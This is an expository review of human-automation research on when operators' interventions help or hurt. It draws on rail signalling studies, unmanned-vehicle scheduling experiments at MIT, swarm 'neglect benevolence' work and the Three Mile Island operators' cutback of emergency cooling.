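The researchers classify these interventions as disuse of the automation, but their data can't show whether the interventions were mistakes, because they didn't measure train delays or record why signallers intervened. A signaller who intervened for 19 per cent of the session might have been interfering with software that was working well or preventing delays it would have caused.

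One signaller's behaviour is another reason for caution. Balfe and colleagues observed him twice at the same workstation, which was reportedly running smoothly both times, but he intervened far more in one session than in the other, and they couldn't explain why. He filled in the questionnaire only once, so nobody knows whether his trust had changed.

### Ignoring an aid that is better than you are

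In a signalling centre, it is hard to tell how good the software is compared with the person, but researchers can set this in advance in a laboratory. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job. The students judged whether products were faulty from the length of vertical bars in pictures, and half the products were faulty.

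The students first did the task alone. They then worked with an aid that showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green cue for "pass". The cues were right 90 per cent of the time for half the students and 70 per cent of the time for the other half. The researchers had chosen pictures that an unaided person would judge correctly around 80 per cent of the time. Within each half, some students heard after every decision whether they had been right.

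Wiczorek and Meyer scored performance with *d′*, a measure of how well someone can tell faulty products from good ones. A score of zero is no better than guessing, and higher scores are better.

| | Better aid | Weaker aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Student with aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Student with aid and feedback | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Without an aid, the students averaged 1.8. Those with the better aid and no feedback didn't score significantly higher, although they could have scored 2.6 by copying every cue. Those with the weaker aid would have done better to ignore it, but they followed it often enough to score below the unaided students.

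Wiczorek and Meyer expected too much self-confidence to help explain the first result. After the training sessions, students trusted the better aid about as much as they trusted themselves, with average ratings of 3.4 and 3.5 out of 5, when they should have trusted it more. They may have had too much confidence in themselves or too little trust in the aid, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

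Other results count against overconfidence. Students who had been more confident when working alone were no less likely to follow the aid. The comparison between trust and confidence also can't explain why students followed an aid that they rated well below themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer rejected overconfidence as the main cause. They suggest that the students saw the job as teamwork and, because nobody had told them how to divide it, gave some weight to both the aid's opinion and their own, regardless of which was better.

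This doesn't rule out overconfidence elsewhere, because every student got feedback during training that may already have corrected an inflated opinion of their own skill. But if the teamwork explanation is right, people sometimes intervene because of how they see their job. An operator whose title is "supervisor" may feel that she ought to be doing something.

Trust partly predicted behaviour. Students who trusted the aid more after training were more likely to follow its green cues, but not its red ones. The correlation for green cues was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. It also pools students who had a good aid with students who had a poor one, so some of it may arise because people both trust and follow a better aid.

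Feedback had a much clearer effect on behaviour than on trust. With the better aid, it doubled the students' tendency to go along with green cues, from 0.6 to 1.2 on the researchers' scale. Trust was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without it. The difference wasn't significant, although the paper's summary lists higher trust among the benefits.

### Can intervention measure distrust?

Patton reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their actual dependence on it, and concluded that the two are related, but too weakly for one to serve as a measure of the other. Dependence may also affect trust. Patton cites an early suggestion by Thomas Sheridan, a pioneer of research on supervisory control, that depending on something makes us trust it more because we want to trust what we depend on. If so, intervening for a reason unrelated to trust could make an operator trust the automation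 less.

Suppose three operators run Clare's four-vehicle mission. The first intervenes ten times because she doubts the scheduler. The second also intervenes ten times, but because she keeps learning from chat messages about targets that the scheduler has no data on. The third distrusts the scheduler more than the other two do, but she is so busy identifying targets that she intervenes only twice. Judging trust by the number of interventions would make the first two look equally trusting and the third look the most trusting.

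Undertrust depends on how good the automation is as well as how much the operator trusts it, so even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't be enough to show it. If the scheduler is bad at choosing where to search, the first operator's doubts may be well calibrated. To establish that she trusts it too little, a researcher would have to ask about her trust and her self-confidence separately, then rerun the mission without her interventions to see whether it went better. That rerun is possible in a simulation but not in a real signalling centre.

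The experiments support the first link in the loop as a tendency, since people who trust automation less usually take over from it more. But they don't justify treating many interventions as evidence that an operator trusts the automation too little.

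## When intervening costs more than it gains: supervising many unmanned vehicles

The signalling study couldn't show whether interventions helped, because nobody measured train delays. Simulated missions with unmanned vehicles end with a score, such as the share of the map searched or the number of victims found, so researchers can check whether people who intervene more get better results. Mary Cummings and her colleagues at MIT ran several experiments of this kind. More intervention went with better results in some experiments and worse results in others.

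### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested what happens when operators are prompted to consider new plans more often. They used the same simulation as Clare's later thesis. The scheduler could produce a new plan within seconds, but the experimenters held plans back so that the button lit up and the alert sounded only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could ignore these prompts and could also request a new plan at any time.

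To review a plan, the operator leaves the map for a second screen, where she compares the proposed plan with the current one and accepts it, rejects it or tries to change it. Meanwhile, the vehicles carry on with the last plan she approved and can swap tasks among themselves, so an unanswered prompt doesn't stop the mission. If each review takes 15 seconds and she answers every prompt, reviews take up an eighth of her time when prompts come every 120 seconds, a third when they come every 45 seconds and half when they come every 30. She also has to identify targets and read chat messages in the time left.

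More frequent prompts raised the operators' workload, measured as utilisation, and worsened their performance. Because the experimenters set the prompt rate, the difference probably comes from the prompts rather than from some operators' tendency to replan often. This is good evidence for the middle of Clare's loop, where extra work harms results, but it provides little evidence about the start, since an operator who opens a plan in response to an alert isn't acting out of distrust.

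At least a third of operators in the 2010 study ignored the preset intervals between prompts, according to *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), a follow-up in which operators could adjust the prompts. When the prompts came every 120 seconds, operators generally couldn't wait and replanned in between. Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own raised their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Operators who worked well with the scheduler, whom the researchers labelled "Consenters", had a lower workload and better results.

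This resembles Clare's loop, but nobody assigned operators to consent or not, so overload could have caused the poor cooperation rather than resulted from it. For example, an operator with three unidentified targets on her map may have no time for a plan when the alert sounds. If she looks at it a minute later, unprompted, the log records her as ignoring the automation and then replanning on her own schedule. Skill could also explain part of the pattern. People who had played video games tended to collaborate more with the automation and perform better, perhaps because they were quicker with the screens.

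Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft in general. These attitudes are closer to the distrust that is supposed to start the loop, but someone can dislike military drones and still think this scheduler makes good plans.

In Clare's (2010) master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, the scheduler frustrated about 35 per cent of the participants, one of whom complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". The participant may well have been right. The scheduler scored plans by a fixed set of goals that operators in this experiment could not change, so they could express disagreement only by rejecting plans, altering them or asking for new ones. Even an operator with a good reason to object might have made the mission worse by objecting every twenty seconds.

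### The best of sixty missions

The later data in Clare's doctoral thesis seem to contradict the experiment with prompts. Thirty people each ran two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. This time the prompts did not come at fixed intervals, and the operators could change the scheduler's priorities. Clare grouped the 60 missions by how much of the map the vehicles had searched by the end, then compared the 11 in the best group with the 26 in the worst.

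To find out what the scheduler could do by itself, Clare also ran a mission with an "obedient" operator, who accepted every plan unchanged and never marked an area to be searched. This operator still did the jobs the software couldn't, such as identifying targets. The vehicles covered 56.2 per cent of the map, compared with an average of 61.7 per cent with ordinary operators and 76.6 per cent in the best group.

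Operators in the best group intervened more than those in the worst group. They marked an average of 4.42 search areas every two minutes, against 2.38 in the worst group, or about 44 and 24 per mission. They also asked for new plans more often and spent less time examining them. After the mission, they rated themselves less satisfied with the scheduler's plans.

Under Clare's loop, intervening this much should have overloaded these operators, but their utilisation wasn't significantly higher than the worst group's. Their speed is a likely reason. An operator who reviews ten plans for twelve seconds each is busy for two minutes, as is one who reviews fifteen for eight seconds each. The workload from intervening therefore depends on how long each intervention takes as well as how many there are. The operators also had time to spare, since average utilisation started at about 60 per cent and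 then fell. However, the comparison included only 37 missions, so it could have missed a modest difference in workload.

Replanning also meant something different in these missions. The system now prompted the operator whenever the scheduler had a clearly better plan, so answering quickly was a way of cooperating with the software. It also displayed a notice after each new search area, encouraging the operator to replan so that a vehicle would go there. An operator who replanned often may therefore have been a Consenter by the earlier experiment's standards, and the number of replans can't distinguish her from someone who kept demanding new plans because she disliked the ones she had.

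The search areas are a clearer case of intervention, and the scheduler's short-sighted search method is a good explanation for why they helped. The vehicles shared information, but each chose the plan that was best locally, so together they could neglect a distant corner of the map. Earlier work on the same software had shown that either a global search method or a person helping the local one would do better than the local method alone. An operator who marked the dark north-east corner was making up for the software's local planning.

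The best operators may have intervened because they trusted the scheduler less. Clare had no direct measure of trust, so he used satisfaction ratings instead. Across the missions, less satisfied operators marked more search areas. The correlation was −0.394, so satisfaction accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation. But satisfaction with plans isn't the same as trust, and operators gave their ratings after the mission, so intervening might have lowered their satisfaction. Someone who had spent twenty minutes correcting the scheduler might be less satisfied because she had seen so many of its mistakes.

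Clare's explanation is that the best operators lowered their trust to an appropriate level earlier in the mission than the others did. That could be true, but one rating at the end can't show when anyone's opinion changed.

The group differences are less certain than they look. Clare chose the groups by their results, so luck probably helped some missions into the best group. The tests treat missions as independent, although each person ran two. The obedient figure appears to come from a single run, and another run might have covered a few points more or less. That matters for the average operator, who was only 5.5 points ahead, but hardly for the best group, which was 20 points ahead.

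The missions may not have been equally easy, either. Clare's master's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that operators did better in the mission where the orders changed than in the one where they stayed the same. A mission could therefore have been in the best group partly because of its orders.

Whether an operator replanned too much can also depend on which of her objectives we think matters most. The simulation counted an area as searched once a vehicle had passed through it, so scoring by area coverage rewarded operators who kept sending vehicles to new ground. But the targets could move, so the scheduler deliberately sent vehicles back to places where a target might have since appeared, and these return visits earned no credit. When Clare regrouped the missions by the number of targets found, he saw no significant differences between what the best and worst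 operators had done. In a follow-up on the same kind of system, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well.

The worst group is the hardest to fit into the loop. Clare fitted a simple model of the search to the data and estimated that the vehicles in these missions searched 2.4 map cells a second, against 2.9 for the scheduler with an obedient operator. These operators seem to have done worse than if they had never intervened, but excessive intervention is a poor explanation, because they were more satisfied with the scheduler and intervened less than the best group. Perhaps they marked the wrong areas, or left good plans waiting while they examined them. Some of the gap must also come from selecting the worst missions and comparing them with one ordinary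 run.

### Finding victims with 24 robots

The vehicles in Clare's missions took only general directions. In a search-and-rescue experiment by Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, described in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, an operator could drive a robot herself, which researchers call teleoperation. Teleoperation is a much more demanding way to intervene, because an operator driving one robot can pay little attention to the rest.

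Forty-eight people worked in pairs, and each pair supervised 24 simulated robots looking for victims inside a building. Some pairs shared all the robots, and in others each person had twelve. The robots planned their own routes and sent back pictures, which were displayed together at a small size. When an operator spotted a victim, she selected the robot that had sent the picture, drove it until the victim was back in view and marked the victim's position on a map to within a metre. After fifteen minutes of training, each pair did three 25-minute sessions, with 34 victims in new places each time.

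Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, later reanalysed the 144 trials, three per person. They sorted the trials into three main groups, low, medium and high, by how often the operator took manual control, and set aside seven that fitted none of them. Operators found significantly fewer victims in the low group than in the other two. They took control much more often in the high group than in the medium group but found no more victims.

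If the relationship is causal, the early interventions were worth making and the later ones gained nothing. The average gain per intervention would hide this. Suppose an operator finds six victims with no interventions, ten with twenty and ten with forty. With forty, she finds four more victims than with none, so her interventions look worthwhile on average, but the last twenty took up her time without helping her find any more.

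They may also have made the work feel more hurried. Gao and colleagues found that, of the six NASA-TLX scales, only temporal demand, the feeling of time pressure, differed between the groups. The overall score didn't, although their abstract says that the operators who used manual control most reported higher workload. The original paper found practically no correlation between the total time each person spent driving and the overall score (−0.004), but a moderate one between driving time and mental demand (0.372). Perhaps many short spells of driving feel rushed and long ones take more thought.

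#### Was it distrust?

The researchers didn't measure trust in this experiment but inferred it from operators' behavior and interviews. Operators spent more time driving in later sessions, and many said in interviews that the route planner did a poor job and couldn't be trusted. They complained that robots kept returning to places they had already explored and left others untouched.

The interviews are reasonable evidence that people had doubts about the planner. The rise in driving time is weaker evidence that those doubts were growing, because the operators were also gaining practice. The original paper reported that the number of victims found depended on the order of the sessions and attributed this to learning. Under the rule Lee and Moray proposed, an operator who becomes more confident in her own driving should take over more often even if her opinion of the planner stays the same.

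Operators also had to drive a robot into position to mark a victim, so those who noticed more victims had more reason to take control. The low group may have found fewer victims because they drove less, or they may have driven less because they noticed fewer victims. We can't determine which from the grouping, and the second explanation has nothing to do with trust.

How the software handled switching between robots also affected how often people took control. Each pair did one session with no advice about when to switch, one in which the software suggested switching after 30 seconds, and one in which it switched for them five seconds after the warning. When the software forced the switch, operators took control an average of 50 times, for about 22 seconds each. When it only suggested switching, they took control 42 times on average, for about 29 seconds each. The 2013 analysis doesn't separate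 these sessions. Some trials may therefore have landed in the high group because the software kept interrupting the operator, which would also explain why she felt short of time.

The experimenters imposed the interruptions, so comparing those conditions gives evidence of cause and effect that the grouping can't. Breaking manual control into shorter and more frequent spells made no significant difference to the number of victims found. But among pairs who had divided the robots between them, it affected how long a victim was on camera before an operator marked the position. This took an average of 88 seconds with suggestions, 103 with no advice and 129 with forced changes. Gao and colleagues suggest that operators needed extra time to regain situation awareness after each interruption. If so, the time an intervention takes includes the time needed to work out what has happened everywhere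 else.

Driving brought modest gains. Pairs who drove more explored more of the building (a correlation of 0.431) and deleted fewer of their own marks, probably because they had driven closer before marking. Driving time accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in victims marked by individual operators, and had no detectable relationship with the number of victims found by pairs.

### Justified distrust and undertrust

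The operators who complained about the route planner and the least satisfied operators in Clare's missions had a low opinion of automation that performed part of its task poorly. Lee and See would describe that opinion as well calibrated rather than as undertrust.

There is some independent evidence of the weakness in Clare's scheduler. Engineers had already shown that its search could be improved, and the obedient mission gives a rough idea of what it achieved alone. An operator who doubted it and kept marking search areas was probably right to do both. If the scheduler had used a much better search method, the same doubts and interventions might have been undertrust.

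The evidence on the rescue robots is more mixed. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lewis, Wang and others in a similar simulation, in which automatic route planning improved results compared with manual control, though it may have weakened situation awareness. So the planner could deserve the complaints and still be better than manual control. An operator who said she didn't trust it might have meant that she should correct it now and then, which was about right, or that she should drive all twelve robots herself, which went too far.

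An operator can also judge the automation correctly and still be wrong to intervene. Suppose a scheduler's plan would cover 50 per cent of the map, a good plan would cover 75, and the operator's changes reduce coverage to 45. Her low opinion of the scheduler is correct, but she overestimates her ability to improve on its plan. Building up her trust in the scheduler might stop her from interfering, but only by giving her a false belief about it. Practice at choosing search areas, or an accurate score showing the effect of her changes, would help her more.

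A poor result after an intervention does not show whether the operator trusted the automation too little or corrected it badly. To find out, researchers could give the same people a good planner and a bad one without telling them which is which, and ask about trust during the mission. Well-calibrated operators would come to trust the good planner more and correct it less. Operators who undertrust automation would correct the good planner about as often as the bad one, and their results would be worse than the good planner could have achieved alone.

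## Intervening too early: robot swarms

Reviewing a plan or driving a robot takes time that an operator may need for other tasks. With a robot swarm, a command can make things worse even when the operator has plenty of time, because it may arrive before the robots have settled after the previous one.

A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their near neighbours, without a central computer planning for the group. To get a swarm moving in one direction, a designer can have every robot repeatedly turn to the average of its own heading and its neighbours' headings. Suppose three robots in a row point at 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and the two at the ends can sense only the one in the middle. After one round of averaging they point at 15, 40 and 60 degrees, so the gap between the end robots has halved from 90 degrees to 45. It halves again in every later round, falling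 below six degrees after the fourth. If the operator sends a new heading after the first round and each robot misreads it differently, the robots have to start again.

Research on supervising several robots had mostly assumed that robots do worse the longer a person ignores them. Neglect tolerance is the time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops. Designers use it to estimate how many robots one person can handle. If each robot works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, she can attend to three others while the first works alone, so she can handle at most four. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, calls this kind of estimate an upper bound with many practical limits.

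*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) proposed neglect benevolence, in contrast to neglect tolerance. A system has this property if waiting before the next command can improve the result. The operator of a swarm can therefore intervene too early as well as too late, which is the danger with a neglect-tolerant robot.

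### Why waiting can help

A single robot at position 0 on a line is enough to show the effect. Its speed always equals its remaining distance from its goal, so it slows down as it gets close. It is heading for 10 when the operator learns that it should go to 5 instead. It counts as arrived once it stays within 0.05 of the goal.

If she redirects it at once, its distance from the new goal after *t* seconds is 5 × e^(−t). This distance falls to 0.05 after about 4.6 seconds, and the robot spends half of that time covering the last tenth of the distance. If she leaves it heading for 10, its position is 10 × (1 − e^(−t)), and it passes 5 after about 0.69 seconds. If she redirects it to 5 at that moment, it stops where it is.

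| Wait before the command | Total time to settle at 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 0.69 seconds | 0.69 seconds |
| 1 second | 4.3 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

Waiting helps because the robot passes the new goal quickly on its way to the old one. If she waits more than about 1.1 seconds, though, she would have done better to redirect it immediately. If the old goal had been at −10, any wait would have carried the robot further away. The example also exaggerates the benefit, since a real robot has momentum and couldn't stop instantly at 5.

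*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defined the idea formally. As Sycara, one of the paper's authors, explains it, the definition starts from a system's dynamics, a performance measure, a goal and one human input. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the input in that state leads to a worse result than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. In the example, the robot is in a neglect benevolent state as long as it is still clearly short of 5.

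Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time for the input. According to Sycara, the proof covers every stable linear system whose rules stay the same over time. However, the definition requires only one state in which waiting helps, so the proof doesn't show that operators often meet such states, or that waiting helps much when they do.

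In one of Sycara's simulated examples, the operator sends a command as soon as the goal changes, and the swarm splits, so only four robots reach the new goal. All of them reach it when the operator delays the command. In another example, robots are changing formation, and a command at 10.0 seconds is too early because the best time is 20.6 seconds. This means an operator can meet some deadlines only by waiting to send the command. Thome (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, a student poster with the same title as the paper, demonstrated the principle on small physical robots, but a demonstration can't establish how often it matters.

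### Forty robots and a ten-second delay

Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm could drive past targets without finding them. Participants had a worksheet showing which regions had many targets and which had few.

The operator could stop the robots or give them a heading. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. A third command, "apply constraints", pulled distant robots together and pushed crowded ones apart. The designers didn't apply these constraints automatically, because the extra movement would have made it harder for the robots to estimate one another's headings.

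Each operator did the task three times, in random order. One version had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture took another ten to come back, so the operator had to wait twenty seconds to see what a command had done. The third version had the same delay, but the display predicted where the robots were going.

| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
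|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Area covered in target-rich regions (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is a measure from graph theory that is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups, and higher when the links between robots make it harder to split. With a delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm held together significantly better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because the delay made people wait and gave the robots longer to settle.

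The evidence on the actual task, finding targets, is less favourable. On average, people found the most targets when there was no delay, which is also when they gave the most commands. Walker's later doctoral thesis cites this experiment as showing that people who gave frequent commands performed worse. The connectivity results fit that claim, but the target counts suggest the opposite.

These averages don't disprove neglect benevolence either, since the delay also gave people an out-of-date picture of the swarm. In the version with prediction, which reduces that problem, people gave about a third fewer commands than with no delay, but the number of targets they found and the area they covered did not differ significantly. Many of the extra commands people gave without the delay may therefore have gained little, although an experiment with 21 participants could have missed a modest loss in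 performance.

The right time for a command also depended on what the operator wanted. Walker and colleagues divided the missions into three equal groups by how often operators issued the constraints after a heading. In the group that did this most often, the swarm was better connected but strayed further from the intended heading. In the group that did it least often, more of the headings led to agreement, but the swarm covered less ground. All three groups found similar numbers of targets. An early command to close up was therefore useful for keeping the swarm together but premature if the operator wanted an accurate heading.

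### Learning when to act

Nagavalli and colleagues suggested in 2014 that software could calculate the best moment to send a command, because operators have a limited ability to judge it. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested this ability in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*. A swarm was moving into one formation when the goal changed to another, and the operator had to choose when to send the command. Since the researchers could calculate the best moment, they could measure how far each person's timing was from it.

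People learned to approximate the best timing, and displays helped when they showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on. This is better evidence about timing than a count of commands, because it compares when each person intervened with when they should have. But the swarm had known dynamics and needed only one input, whereas an operator in the field might also have to decide whether the goal had changed.

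In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016) made the task much harder. Their operators had to help 25 simulated robots gather into one cluster in an arena divided by walls. Most operators could connect to only one robot at a time and couldn't see the whole arena. Left alone, the robots formed small clusters but couldn't find each other around the walls, and on average 42 per cent ended up in the largest cluster.

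Untrained operators without an overall view did no better than a program that gave random commands. They waited about three to six seconds before acting. Three experts from the development team waited 43 seconds on average and got 85 per cent of the robots into one cluster. The researchers suggest that the wait let small clusters form, which the experts could then lead around the walls as groups. In one trial, the robots had formed three clusters after four minutes, and the expert then brought them together one by one.

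Waiting may have been a sign of expertise more than a cause of success. The experts had hours of practice, and they spent more of their time reading sensors and less moving robots. Untrained people who could see the whole arena gathered 90 per cent of the robots after an average wait of 11.5 seconds, so a long wait wasn't necessary if the operator could see what was happening. When those people lost the overall view in later trials, they went back to acting after 3.4 seconds, so watching the swarm once hadn't taught them to wait.

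### Fewer commands aren't always better

If early commands do harm, a designer might limit how often the operator can intervene. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tried this in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), with 36 people and a simulated swarm of 100 robots modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. The robots explored, returned to a hub to report what they had found, and recruited others until enough of them agreed on a site. An operator could place beacons to attract robots to an area, but continuing to place them could prevent the swarm from ever agreeing.

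Some people could have up to eight beacons at once and others only one. A third group had one beacon, plus software that limited how many robots it could call away before earlier ones had returned. The software had worked well in tests with scripted operators, but it didn't work well with people:

| Who guided the swarm | Best site chosen |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| People with up to eight beacons | 69% |
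| People with one beacon | 61% |
| People with one beacon and the limiting software | 50% |

The overall differences between the three groups weren't statistically significant, but the effect of limiting beacons depended on what the operators knew. With an accurate map, operators with one beacon chose the best site in 11 of 12 trials. Those with eight chose it in 6 of 12, and in 4 of those 12 trials the swarm never settled on a site. When the map was wrong or incomplete, operators with eight beacons did better, probably because they explored more and discovered the errors.

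Ashcraft and colleagues also saw swarms get stuck between two sites of similar quality, and people with too little influence couldn't push them towards either one. Waiting longer wouldn't have helped in those cases. A fixed limit on commands blocks useful ones along with premature ones, so it is a poor substitute for knowing whether the swarm is still settling.

### When an unsettled swarm looks like a failing one

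An operator can see a swarm accurately and still intervene too early. Just after a heading command, the robots in Walker and colleagues' experiment pointed in many directions because each had misread the command. An operator who can't project that they will soon settle on a common heading may think the command has failed and send it again, which scatters their headings again. If the swarm needs twenty seconds to settle and she resends the command every ten, it never settles, which seems to confirm her belief that the command doesn't work. Her mistake is in projection, and she could make it even with a very low workload.

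Trust could turn this mistake into a reinforcing loop. A disorderly swarm lowers the operator's trust, lower trust leads to another command, and the command creates more disorder. Unlike Clare's loop, this one doesn't need attentional overload.

Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, gives some evidence of a link between disorder and trust. In the study, 22 people searched for hidden targets with 32 simulated robots. They rated their trust in the swarm during each trial, and afterwards rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. Trust was lower when the robots' headings were more scattered, and this scatter accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in trust. The number of targets found accounted for less than 5 per cent, and was only marginally significant. People therefore seem to have judged the swarm more by how orderly it looked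 than by how many targets it found.

In one trial, participants rated their trust after every command. When they reported distrust, the swarm was more spread out and its robots' headings were more scattered. This fits the proposed loop, but the doubts may have been reasonable. In two of the three trials, there were five moments when Walker deliberately weakened the robots' tendency to align, so disorder was sometimes a real fault. Changing direction can also scatter a swarm, so people who gave more commands may have created more of the disorder they distrusted.

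Walker also gave half the participants extra information, including links between the robots and a graph of the swarm's size. These participants reported a higher workload and, in a questionnaire after each trial, lower trust, but didn't find significantly more targets. He found no significant evidence that the extra workload explained the lower trust, although the sample was small. Many participants called the extra information distracting or unnecessary. Walker suggests drawing it on the swarm itself, for example as a cone that narrows as the robots' headings converge. That might help an operator see that the robots are settling and that she should wait.

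Walker recorded trust, workload and commands together, but he didn't calculate the best moment for each command, so his results can't show whether distrust made people act too early. Nagavalli and colleagues did so, but their reported results concern timing and displays. No swarm experiment seems to have measured both trust and workload while also comparing the timing of commands with a known optimum.

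*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) compared pairs of operators who could choose how to control their robots with pairs who had to use assigned methods. Having the choice was more demanding but also more engaging for one operator in each pair, and both operators reported more trust. So more work went with more trust, the opposite of what Clare's loop would predict.

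In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers worked with a robot swarm through a language model that helped plan the swarm's tasks. The volunteers felt less pressure when the robots could finish a sequence of tasks without help, and more when tasks failed and the volunteers had to return to the language model. The failures came before the interventions, so these results don't show that intervening caused the pressure or that anyone would have done better by waiting.

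## Three Mile Island: overriding a safety system that was working

In the experiments with vehicles and robot swarms, the worst result of a bad intervention was a low score. On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back an emergency cooling system that had correctly started by itself, and part of the reactor's core melted.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which published its report, *The Need for Change*, in October 1979. The commission found that if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, it would have prevented the damage to the core despite the leak that caused the trouble.

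### The first minutes

In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to drive a turbine. The pressure keeps the reactor's own water from boiling. The pressurizer, a tank of water with steam above it, controls the pressure. A relief valve on top opens if the pressure gets too high.

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the feedwater pumps began to stop. The water in the reactor grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor then shut itself down, but its radioactive material still gave off about 6 per cent of the earlier heat. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

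| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds after the first pump stopped | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but stays open |
| 2 minutes | Two emergency pumps start automatically and add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil |
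| 5:14 a.m. | Operators turn off two of the four pumps that circulate water through the core, and the other two 27 minutes later |
| 6:22 a.m. | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |
| About 7:20 a.m. | Operators turn the emergency pumps back on, for 18 minutes |

About 32,000 gallons of water escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the system's capacity, at an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps had been adding water at about three times that rate, but after the operator cut them back, they added less than a third of the average leak rate. The comparison is rough because water would have leaked faster if the pumps had kept the pressure up.

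### Why the operators thought there was too much water

The relief valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, not whether the valve had shut. The operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

The operators also had no gauge for the water around the core. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that nobody had thought one necessary, because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, and assumed that if the pressurizer had enough water, the core did too.

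That level began to rise 48 seconds into the accident, at first because a pump was adding water faster than it was leaking out. After another minute the steam generators boiled dry, and the water in the reactor heated and expanded, which pushed the level higher. Once water in the reactor began to boil, the steam forced more water into the pressurizer. The gauge was reading correctly, but a high level no longer meant the core was covered.

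The operators' training made this worse. They had learned never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water, because that would make the pressure much harder to control and might damage the equipment. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the high-pressure injection pumps that supplied emergency cooling, testified that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". Given his training and the gauge reading, cutting back the pumps was reasonable.

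Other readings should have changed his mind. The pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which the commission considered a clear sign of a leak. The pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot, and under one emergency procedure, 200 degrees Fahrenheit in that pipe meant an open valve. But the temperature there had often been close to 200 before the accident because of a small leak. The recorded temperature reached 285, but the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of about 230, which he attributed to heat left over from when the valve had first opened.

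By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water. The commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. In 1979 nobody knew how much fuel had melted, and the commission cited one estimate of zero to a few tons. The NRC now calls the accident a partial meltdown and reports that the plant released little radiation, with no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public.

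### How much of the loop is in the record

The operators faced heavy demands. The commission counted more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even on ordinary days, so a lit alarm didn't necessarily mean anything was wrong. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, said afterwards that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel".

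Overload probably explains some of what the operators missed. Fourteen seconds in, an operator saw that the backup feedwater pumps were running but didn't notice two lights showing that closed valves blocked their water. This was a failure of perception, and nobody corrected it for eight minutes. Overload only partly explains it, since a maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The closed valves added to the confusion, but the commission concluded that they made no significant difference to the outcome.

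The operators read the right gauge accurately but misunderstood what the pressurizer level meant. Poor comprehension explains this error better than overload does. George Kunder, a senior technical manager, arrived at 4:45, after the first rush of alarms, and was also puzzled because he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. The commission found that managers and engineers were slow to understand the damage even after they took charge.

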